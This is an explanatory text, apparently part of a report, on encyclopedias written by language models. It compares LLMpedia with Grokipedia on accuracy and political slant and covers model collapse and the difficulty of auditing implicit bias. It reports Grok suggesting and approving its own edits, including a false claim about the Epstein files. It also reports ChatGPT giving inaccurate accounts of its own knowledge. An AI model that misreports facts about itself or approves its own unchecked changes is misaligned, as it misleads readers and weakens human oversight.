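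To check an article, another model, gpt-4.1-nano, splits it into up to ten claims. It compares each claim with evidence the program found by searching only for the subject's name, so that the article's content cannot influence the search, and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. A person reviewed 99 of these labels, 33 of each kind, and the corrected totals were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable.

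Wikipedia covered 567 of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects from gpt-5-mini's encyclopedia. For these subjects, it supported 68.4 percent of the claims and refuted 1.2 percent, leaving 30.5 percent unverifiable. Between one step and six steps from Bush in the crawl, the supported share fell from 94 to 56 percent and the unverifiable share rose from 4 to 43 percent. Wikipedia refuted no more than 2 percent of the claims at any distance.

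For subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, the program searched 133 other selected websites. It found usable evidence for 311 of 433 such subjects, and this evidence supported 57.6 percent of the claims.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that gpt-5-mini does not make more false statements about obscure subjects, and that outside sources simply don't cover the facts it has learned. The data do not establish this, because few claims would be refuted if sources contained little about a subject, whether the claims were true or invented. The share of true claims about subjects in Wikipedia could be anywhere from 68 percent, if every unverifiable claim is false, to about 99 percent, if every one is true. The argument about rare facts suggests that errors should be more common where there is less text to learn from.

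Some claims that cannot be verified from Wikipedia are true. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language technology research, six of ten claims could not be verified there, but other websites supported five of them. However, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) acknowledge in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper on the project's website, that the evidence cannot separate obscure knowledge from plausible invention. They also warn that some articles may describe things that do not exist.

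The other two models wrote about 120,000 articles each. For comparison, Saeed and Razniewski took the first 120,000 from gpt-5-mini and sampled 1,000 subjects from each model's set. For subjects that have a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia supported 78.6 percent of the claims by gpt-5-mini, 77.6 percent of those by a version of DeepSeek-V3, and 64.5 percent of those by Llama 3.3. All three crawls began with Bush, but only 7.3 percent of the subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, so which people and places receive an article depends heavily on the model.

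### The same facts from different political viewpoints

Saeed and Razniewski also tested whether instructions can slant an encyclopedia without making it less accurate. They gave the three models a left-leaning, a conservative or a neutral scientific persona. Each model wrote about the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia and, as an uncontroversial comparison, ancient Babylon. The persona applied at every stage, so it could affect which subjects received articles as well as the wording. The researchers then counted words from lists they associated with particular viewpoints.

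In articles on Dutch colonization, the left-leaning persona used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative persona, which used more of the language of development. In articles on civil rights, the left-leaning persona gave more attention to grassroots organizers, while the conservative one focused on established institutions. The political differences disappeared in articles on Babylon. Of 648 comparisons across the study, 37 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

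Accuracy hardly changed between personas. For the same model and topic, precision (the supported share of all claims that were either supported or refuted) differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. A claim-by-claim fact-checker could therefore approve both a left-leaning and a conservative history of Dutch colonization, even if each left out what the other emphasized.

The word counts are a crude measure of slant. In gpt-5-mini's articles on the Malay people, the left-leaning version contained 13 words from the left-leaning list and the neutral version 2. But the matches included "kinship", "customary law" and "rulers", which a historian of any political view might use.

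## Generated encyclopedias and the return of their errors

Unlike LLMpedia, which exists for research, Grokipedia is meant for the public. It is the best-known encyclopedia written by a language model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles by its model Grok. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia had more than six million articles by August 2026, and they cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June.

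### How Grok writes and corrects articles

xAI has not published its method, so the main description comes from Musk. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes Musk as saying that Grok went through the top million Wikipedia articles to "add, modify and delete", using whatever else was publicly available online. Many articles state that they adapt Wikipedia's text. A plagiarism checker found a 96 percent match between the two sites' articles on "Monday", but Grokipedia's had none of the 22 references in Wikipedia's.

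Readers can suggest a change to a Grokipedia article and cite a source, but they cannot edit the article themselves. Grok decides whether to make the change. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), one contributor describes this as trying to persuade the AI to change its mind. In the first few months, the median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes.

Grok also suggests changes itself. By February 2026 it was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people, so it was not approving its own automatically, but these rates don't show whether it approved the right ones. On January 31, for example, Grok suggested adding to the article on Musk that the files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him. The batch released the day before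 mentioned him several times. The same error that leads Grok to make a suggestion may also lead it to accept that suggestion on review.

Reviews of suggested edits stopped on April 24, 2026. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions in the following three months, which left 13,002 suggestions waiting. Of the submissions, 97 percent were factual updates, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those, so spam does not explain the halt. The log of past decisions was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite of the log on March 14, it showed many accepted edits as rejected, although the articles still contained some of the changes.

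*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that Grokipedia resumed updates in late September. The site again shows readers' requests and whether Grok approved them. Wikipedia discloses more, including every change to an article and details about the editors.

### Errors in the articles

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found two Grokipedia articles under his name. One merges him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. GPTKB v1.5 had the same weakness when it identified things by name alone. The other article is about the right man, but he counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Only seven seemed to be inventions. Wikipedia's article about him has 700 words and no errors, though Adair complains that it highlights trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. He also says Grokipedia is good at finding details that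 Wikipedia lacks.

Other people have found different kinds of error in their own entries. A writer for Prospect found that Grok had made up the subtitle of their first book. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an entry that falsely accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, a claim Grok had copied from a source. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, also traced several inaccuracies to bad sources. He says in *Grokipedia* that Grok lacks the judgment to doubt a source, particularly when that source conflicts with others.

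A citation can also fail to support a claim. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist said that her father had died in May 2021, but cited a ranking of indie rock songs that *Vice* had published in 2017, four years before the reported death. Tuquero does not say that the date is wrong, and a program that only compared the claim with a list of true facts might have approved it. A reader who wanted to verify the claim would have had to find another source.

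Such examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because people tend to publicize the worst entries. Fact-checkers make mistakes too. PolitiFact listed a statement about the Nobel Prize ceremony as a Grokipedia error, then withdrew the example because Grokipedia had been right.

### Is Grokipedia less biased than Wikipedia?

Musk says that Wikipedia, which he calls "Wokepedia", favors liberal causes and people, and there is some evidence for this. DW's *How unbiased is Elon Musk's Grokipedia really?* (2025) quotes a report for the conservative-leaning Manhattan Institute that found Wikipedia more likely to attach negative sentiment to right-leaning terms than to left-leaning ones. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes this tendency as mild to moderate for public figures, and Wikipedia as neutral overall but less so on politics.

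Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales has called Musk's claims "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) cites a study in which the slant of Wikipedia's political pages faded over time, which suggests that editing reduces bias. The sentiment findings are also hard to interpret, because an article about a politician who has been in more scandals may contain more negative words. The evidence gives Musk's complaint some support, but it falls far short of showing that Wikipedia is propaganda, as he describes it.

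The largest test of whether Grokipedia cites different sources from Wikipedia appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026. Mohammadi and Yasseri compared nearly 18,000 of the most-edited English Wikipedia pages with Grokipedia's articles on the same subjects, measuring political leaning by the news outlets the articles cited. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that Grok had extensively rewritten 66 percent of the articles, making them longer and more complex, with fewer references, and that the rest closely resembled Wikipedia.

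Overall, both encyclopedias relied mainly on left-leaning news sources, but Grokipedia shifted consistently toward right-leaning ones in articles on religion, history, literature and art. The leftward lean of Wikipedia's news sources supports part of Musk's case, but Grokipedia has mostly kept this feature he objects to. The measure is limited because two articles can cite the same newspaper and draw opposite conclusions from it. The most-edited pages also include an unusual number of controversial subjects.

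*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) examined the quality of sources in a nearly complete copy of Grokipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of links to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Wikipedia is bound to do well by its own editors' standards, and Sanger disputes those standards, but Grokipedia also cited more sources that outside scholars rate as low-quality.

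### How Grokipedia describes politicians

An article's wording can lean politically even if its sources do not. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared both sites' biographies of US politicians. For every sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences.

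In February 2026, 89 percent of 572 Republicans had a biography that leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The same was true of 53 percent of 590 Democrats, and the average shift for Democrats was almost zero. Judging by party averages alone, Grok appears to slant Republican biographies and leave Democratic ones alone.

Koch and Posztos then used 1,022 politicians' voting records in Congress to place them on a scale from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). In November, moving one unit to the right on this scale raised a biography's lean by 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia. The difference between the two encyclopedias was roughly

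shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

According to this formula, a Democrat at −0.3 hardly moves, one at −0.6 moves left by 0.07, and a Republican at 0.6 moves right by 0.20. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum rather than favoring a party. That fairly describes the slope, but a politician at the middle of the scale also moves right.

The classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing one. Where Wikipedia says that Ohio's governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion law, Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The addition raised the classifier's estimated probability of a conservative author from nearly 0 to nearly 1, although the phrase may accurately describe his position. Article length does not explain the difference between the two encyclopedias, which was about as large among articles of similar length.

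Koch and Posztos also did not find that Grok favored politicians whom Musk had supported. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. With so few people, this comparison can rule out only a large preference. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

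Omissions are harder to measure than wording. DW noted in October 2025 that Grokipedia's article on Musk was much longer than Wikipedia's but did not mention a gesture he made at a rally that many people took for a Nazi salute.

### LLMpedia against Grokipedia

Saeed and Razniewski compared the accuracy of Grokipedia and LLMpedia. They chose 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles with a Grokipedia version and had gpt-5-mini write articles on the same subjects from memory. They checked the Grokipedia and gpt-5-mini articles with the same method as before.

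| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Supported by other websites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted by other websites | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

LLMpedia was more accurate than Grokipedia on every measure, even though Grokipedia's wording was about twice as similar to Wikipedia's. Copying from a good source evidently does not make the added material reliable.

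The lead in supported claims is weak evidence, because an article of 7,000 words will contain more obscure details than one of 2,000, and Wikipedia is less likely to mention them. When Saeed and Razniewski checked claims against other websites instead, the lead shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 2.9. The share of refuted claims is better evidence, because Grokipedia's was more than twice as high with both kinds of source. But the test provides little evidence about obscure subjects, since it covered the subjects of Wikipedia's most-edited pages, and models are trained on a great deal of text about those.

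### How generated articles reach other models

AI systems cite Grokipedia in their answers, so people can receive its statements without visiting the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 such citations, most often in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. The analysis counted citations, so it does not show how many of the cited passages were wrong.

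An assistant that cites an article has usually looked it up to answer a question. This does not change the assistant's underlying model, so correcting the article can correct later answers, but only if somebody is able to correct it. SpaceX first sold shares to the public on June 12, 2026, during the freeze, and Grokipedia's article on the company still omitted this in early August. An assistant that relied on the article would have given an outdated answer.

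If a model learns a false statement from Grokipedia during training, correcting the article does not correct the model. The developer has to train it again or find another way to correct it. The articles are easy to obtain because Triedman and Mantzarlis released their copy to the public. Mohammadi says in Trinity College Dublin's statement that online encyclopedias are already training material for new language models. This does not show that any company has trained a model on Grokipedia, and outsiders can rarely check because most developers keep their training data secret.

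### Model collapse

When models are repeatedly trained on text generated by earlier models, their output can lose quality and variety. This loss, called model collapse, tends to affect rare content first.

The invented graph of 100 people contains four female engineers. Suppose a model learns every share in the graph exactly and generates 100 new people, a second model learns only from those, and so on. Each person the first model generates has a 4 percent chance of being a female engineer, so the chance that it generates none is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7 percent. If it generates only two, the second model has a 13 percent chance of generating none, and if it generates only one, that chance is 37 percent. Once a generation contains no female engineers, later models have none to learn from and never generate any.

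After ten generations, female engineers have disappeared from about half of all such chains of models, and after twenty from about two-thirds, even though none of the models is biased toward male engineers. The average number of female engineers across many chains remains four, because their number grows in some chains as they disappear from others.

A larger dataset protects a category that makes up 4 percent of it, but not one with only four members. In a graph of a million people, four members of a small ethnic group would have almost the same odds as the four engineers. Facts that appear only once in the training text are at even greater risk.

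Sampling settings that favor likely outcomes speed up the loss. At a temperature of 0.5, with gender drawn first, the expected share of female engineers falls from 4 percent to about 1 percent in one generation. A group of 100 generated people then has about a one in three chance of including no female engineers.

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models produced more and more errors. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

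Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues centered their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), on the argument that new data normally joins the old data instead of replacing it. They proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if the datasets accumulate. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed a similar pattern.

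The invented graph shows why keeping real data helps. If every model learns from the original 100 people plus 100 generated ones, at least 4 of its 200 examples are female engineers, so their share can fall to 2 percent but no lower.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that even 1 percent of generated data can prevent a model from continuing to improve as its training set grows. This does not contradict the earlier proof, which limits how bad a model can become but does not show that more data will improve it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research, so some of the disagreement is over what the term means.

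### Bias under repeated training

Keeping the original data preserves both its rare categories and its skews. Whether repeated training makes the skews worse depends partly on how each model produces its output. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), Taori and Hashimoto found that bias stayed more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. The outputs of the program that labeled every man an engineer and every woman a nurse do not resemble such samples, and a model trained on them would learn those labels as facts.

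Random sampling does not remove the danger to small groups. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot reported in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) that repeated training on generated data reduced the representation of minority groups and the fairness of the results, even when the original dataset was unbiased.

Political slant can grow as well. In *Bias Amplification*, Ze Wang, Zekun Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of US political news, and its articles leaned increasingly to the right. The slant kept growing even with methods that controlled model collapse, such as mixing in real data. A developer who checks only whether the text is still fluent and varied could therefore miss the change.

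These are all laboratory results, and none shows that a deployed model has lost rare facts or become more biased through this loop. The language models in the 2024 collapse experiment and the political news study were small and old by current standards, and the researchers chose exactly what each generation learned from. Commercial developers can filter generated text, add new human writing and correct a model's behavior after the main training.

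Steady improvement in commercial models does not rule it out either, because a model can get better at most tasks while losing facts about people whom few tests cover. Grokipedia's stretched descriptions of politicians and the citations in other systems' answers are both public. To show that a deployed model had learned those descriptions from Grokipedia, researchers would need to know that its training data included the articles, and compare it with a similar model trained without them.

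## Why implicit constraints are hard to audit

To find bias in a model before its output spreads, an auditor has to learn which regularities the model follows. In ARK, the graph generator, these regularities exist only as numbers in a network, so an auditor can look for them in the output or in the numbers. If the model is a language model, the auditor can also ask it which regularities it follows.

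### More rules than anyone can read

If a model learned the rule that a person is a citizen of the country containing the city where their employer has its headquarters, it would usually be right, but it would tend to give people who work abroad the wrong citizenship.

The rule consists of a path of three links and a conclusion. In a graph with 500 relations, each of these four parts could be any of the 500, so there are 500⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁰, possible rules. An auditor who read one per second would need almost 2,000 years. If each of the three links can also run backwards, for instance from a city to the employers based there, there are eight times as many rules.

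Many biased rules also mention particular entities. "The director of a Western is a man", for example, mentions a genre and a gender. The Wikidata datasets that Thanapalasingam and colleagues used for ARK have between 24,000 and 61,000 entities. With 24,000 entities, a rule that mentions two of them can be filled in 576 million ways for each choice of relations. Most of these rules are nonsense, and a program can discard any that match no facts. But somebody still has to judge the rest, and the facts are incomplete.

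### What an absence shows

Suppose an auditor has ARK generate *n* Westerns, looks up the directors and finds no women. If the model's true rate of female directors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that makes this chance less than 5 percent, which is any rate above roughly 3/*n*. After 100 Westerns without a female director, the true rate could still be nearly 3 percent. The auditor would need 299 Westerns without one to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

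Those 299 films are enough to check only Westerns. Checking 20 genres in each of 50 countries would take about 300,000 films. But if women directed 1 percent of the films in all 1,000 combinations, about 50 of the samples would include no films directed by women, just by chance. To be 95 percent confident about all the combinations at once, the auditor would need nearly 1,000 films for each, or almost a million in total.

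An auditor with access to the network can add up the probabilities that ARK assigns to female directors instead of sampling. This is more precise, but the result may depend on what the sequence already contains and in what order, and a graph of five triples has 120 possible orders. ARK also assigns every token at least a tiny probability, so it never strictly excludes female directors, and someone has to decide how low a probability counts as a constraint.

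Absences in GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge graph built from GPT-4.1's output, are easy to overinterpret. Ghosh and colleagues found 189 occupations in it with no women and 203 with no men. One of the occupations with no women is carpenter, with 42 people listed. Even if those 42 were a random sample of the carpenters the model has learned about, the true share of women could be as high as 7 percent.

The graph omits most people's gender, so the people whose gender it states are not a random sample. It states other attributes even less often, giving a disability for 1,273 of its 1.2 million people (0.1 percent) and a sexual orientation for 4,594. Most of the people with a stated disability are those for whom it is relevant, such as Paralympic athletes. An auditor who compared occupations might conclude that the model links disability with sport, when it may only be omitting the disabilities of people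 in other occupations.

Missing triples can also hide a valid rule, such as that marriage is mutual. Only 16 percent of the graph's spouse triples appear in both directions, so an auditor who counted missing triples as false would conclude that this rule fails 84 percent of the time. Missing triples can make a biased rule look perfect too. The graph contains no exceptions to "carpenters are men," but that would be true even if it included several female carpenters whose gender was not recorded.

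### Proxies

Deleting a protected attribute such as gender does not remove its influence if another attribute carries the same information. In the invented graph of 100 people, suppose 15 of the 20 women went to the same girls' school, and 6 of those 15 are nurses and 3 are engineers. Somebody then deletes every gender triple and trains a program to predict occupations from schools.

Nurse is the most common occupation among the 15 former pupils, at 40 percent, and engineer is the most common among the other 85 people, at 44 percent. A program that picks the most likely occupation therefore labels all 15 former pupils nurses, including the 3 engineers, and everyone else an engineer. It is right for 43 of the 100 people. It would be right for 44 if it knew everyone's gender, and for 40 if it knew neither gender nor school. Using the school recovers three of the four correct answers lost by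 deleting gender, so training that rewards accuracy will favor using it.

An auditor who searched this program for rules about gender would find none. Keidar and colleagues warn that bias can hide in relations that do not look sensitive, such as ZIP codes, and that people who choose by hand which relations to check will miss some. They propose scoring a broad set of relations for bias instead. This would catch the girls' school, but not necessarily relations that reveal gender only in combination. With 500 relations, an auditor would have to check 124,750 pairs and about 21 million groups of three to cover combinations of up to three.

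### What models report about themselves

Implicit constraints are hard to audit partly because a language model can't reliably describe its own regularities. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more men or more women. It answered that it would know more men, but the triples from GPT-4.1 contained 1.16 women for every man. It also said it probably knew more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but the graph had 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one.

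Ghosh and colleagues call both answers false. The answer about gender is hard to judge because the graph may mention gender more often for women. The chat system also may not have been running GPT-4.1. The answer about China is more clearly wrong, since the gap is large and fits the graph's general lean toward English-speaking countries. ChatGPT explained that more has been documented about China, but this is a guess about the world's documents, not a count of its own knowledge.

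Questionnaires can also mislead auditors. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard psychological tests of sexism and racism, which ask how far a person agrees with statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." They then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighborhoods to white and Black users. Higher sexism and racism scores correlated with less biased behavior, in some cases strongly, so an auditor who relied on the questionnaires could have chosen the more biased model.

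### Association tests

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with people, who may not admit to a prejudice or may not know they have one. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, "women" shares a key with "family" and when it shares one with "career". In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a version for language models replaces reaction times with choices. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and tells the model to write one of two names, Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

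(home words given to Julia) / (all words given to Julia) + (work words given to Ben) / (all words given to Ben) − 1

The score is 1 if Julia gets all the home words and Ben all the work words, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. In a version about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In a version about race, it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

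Conventional tests had found almost no bias in GPT-4. For instance, when a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98 percent of the time. But across eight models, including GPT-4, the association test found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The exceptions were names of Asian and Hispanic origin. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) also reports that models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

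Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations predict decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. An increase of one point in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did the association test and made the decision in a single prompt, so the word list it had just written may have influenced the decision. The decisions also closely resembled the association test, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit how far the result applies to real use.

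Asking about one person at a time produced less bias. When the question was only whether a female student should study science, GPT-4's answer was yes 91 percent of the time. A knowledge graph usually records one person at a time, so comparisons between two people may overstate the bias that would appear in its triples.

When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers, it largely failed to detect the bias. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT identified the bias in its associations when asked "could you be wrong?". One example does not show that the question works reliably, and an auditor has to suspect an answer before asking it.

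### What the association tests measure

The scores depend on how the model produces its answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Apsel and Jones repeated the test with newer models on 15 stereotypes. They ran each test with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
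|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The drop for Claude is more convincing evidence of reasoning's effect, because only the reasoning setting changed.

Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social content, such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but usually appears near words for bad things. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, which suggests that it does not weaken associations in general. Perhaps it lets the model recognize and avoid a stereotype, in which case the association could still affect answers where the stereotype is less obvious.

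Some scores may not reflect social bias at all. Reasoning barely changed scores on the skin tone test, and Apsel and Jones suggest this is because "dark" and "light" have other meanings with good and bad associations. A model could pair "dark" with unpleasant words because of how people write about nights and moods.

Results from human participants raise another doubt about the word test. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave a version of the test to 40 Dutch speakers. For each word, participants chose between a name associated with a migration background and one that was not. Half the words came from Straattaal, a street language with many borrowed words, and half from standard Dutch. The average score was 0.84, and 100 of the 160 completed tests followed the stereotype perfectly.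 Participants had apparently worked out the two categories and sorted the words accordingly. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the test is indirect but does not capture automatic associations. A high score may therefore mean only that a model knows a stereotype and has no other obvious way to sort the words.

A test with right answers avoids this problem. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026), each question shows one word and two pairs of categories, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". For "salary", the right answer is whichever pair includes "Career". The pairs are then switched to "Female + Career" and "Male + Family". Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower with the switched pairs. GPT-5's accuracy differed by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The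 analysis set aside refusals and badly formatted answers, which could otherwise look like bias. Cohen and Kincaid caution that finding no effect on this test does not prove a model is fair.

Researchers still disagree about whether any such score predicts what a model does elsewhere. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites an adapted association test whose results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of model-generated text. This correlation was far stronger than the questionnaires achieved, but the test concerned neutral words, not social groups.

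In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) objects that evidence of this kind is too easy to find. A model accepts so many prompts that somebody can always construct one that shows a large effect, and researchers have no agreed way of sampling them. She suggests giving more weight to tasks people are likely to give a model, such as ranking job applications. By that standard, a biased set of generated biographies would matter more than a biased word list, though the word list may help an auditor decide which biographies to check.

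### Questions nobody asked

A fixed set of questions covers only what its designers thought to ask. LAMA, a well-known test of the facts in language models, has about 50,000 items, while the knowledge graph GPTKB v1.5 has 100 million triples. The graph has unusual numbers of dates in 1753 and 1758, the years when Carl Linnaeus published the works on which the scientific names of plants and animals are based. Hardly anyone would have thought to test a model for this, but it was easy to see once the dates were in a chart.

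A list of known stereotypes has the same limitation. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) reports that models can develop new social biases as they explore. A questionnaire drawn from research on human prejudice would not include these new biases.

Even when auditors find a fault, they often cannot trace its source because the training data are closed. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, could not check their explanation that GPT-4.1's surplus of women arose because OpenAI had deliberately reduced gender bias in training. If the surplus came from the training text instead, the remedy would be different.

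Bai and colleagues wanted to compare GPT-4's answers with its embeddings, but OpenAI does not release those embeddings. They used two of the company's separate embedding models instead and found a correlation of 0.36 with GPT-4's association scores. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the correlation would be higher or lower with GPT-4's own embeddings. ARK's code, trained models and training graphs are all public, so an auditor could count how many Westerns by women it was trained on.

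### Looking inside a model

Auditors can examine what an open model computes before it answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), Fuentes and Mueller did this with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to find out whether a user's gender, race or income affects the model's estimate of the user's competence.

Each layer of a model turns the sentence it reads into lists of numbers. Fuentes and Mueller averaged these lists separately for expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novice sentences, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Subtracting the novice average from the expert average gives a direction that stands for expertise. In an invented example with two numbers, if the experts average (3, 1) and the novices (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. A user whose description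 produces (2.5, 4) therefore scores 2.5 for expertise.

To check that the direction affects behavior, the researchers added it to the models' activations, a technique called steering, while the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job.

| Model | Hired with expertise added | Hired without steering | Hired with expertise subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
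| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Fuentes and Mueller then had the models answer 2,000 work-related questions, adding a sentence about the user such as "I'm a woman". The expertise score varied with race and other attributes that should make no difference. They measured visible behavior by the reading level of the answers, which hardly changed with race or gender but did change with income. In the hiring task, internal scores also differed between groups, while hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that testing only behavior can miss bias.

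The internal differences vary between models. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. According to the main chart's caption, which is worded more cautiously than the text, there were no significant differences by gender or race. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction may not mean the same thing in every model.

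Steering shows that a large enough push along this direction changes decisions, but not that the differences between groups are that large. The equal hiring rates suggest that they were not in this task. The models were also small, and the questions followed a few fixed templates. An auditor could still use the method to flag a bias that might affect decisions under another prompt or after further training.

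Finding no trace of an attribute inside a model would not show that the model is unbiased. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that training models to behave well can increase implicit bias by making them less likely to represent race internally. Internal analysis also requires the auditor to choose a concept to look for, such as expertise, so it has some of the same limits as a fixed set of questions.

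### Deciding which regularities are unwanted

Even a complete list of a model's regularities would not settle which ones to remove. Keidar and colleagues cite proofs that no program can satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

The invented graph shows why. Of its 80 men, 36 are engineers, and of its 20 women, 4 are. Suppose a program has equal error rates for men and women, correctly identifying 75 percent of the engineers of each gender and wrongly labeling 25 percent of everyone else as engineers. It labels 38 men as engineers, of whom 27 (71 percent) are engineers, and 7 women, of whom only 3 (43 percent) are. The percentages differ because engineers are rarer among the women. Any program that finds some of the engineers but also mislabels some other people would need different error rates for men and women to make these two percentages equal.

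Whether to remove a bias depends on how the model will be used. Keidar and colleagues would remove the influence of gender when a program answers questions about historical figures, but keep it in medical data, where gender can help with diagnosis. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model without any biased associations, because it might be unable to recognize a stereotype. Keidar and colleagues also repeat a warning from Janowicz and colleagues that removing bias follows social norms and could become censorship.

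The records of popes and of US presidents list only men, so a model could learn "popes are men" and "presidents are men" with equal confidence. Only the first reflects an actual rule, the church law that reserves the papacy for men. An auditor needs knowledge from outside the triples to tell the difference.

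## Mining readable rules from the data

A rule miner is a program that searches a knowledge graph for if-then patterns, such as "if a person is female, that person is a nurse", and writes them out in a form an auditor can read. Rule miners usually look for Horn rules, which have any number of conditions and at most one conclusion.

### How miners search

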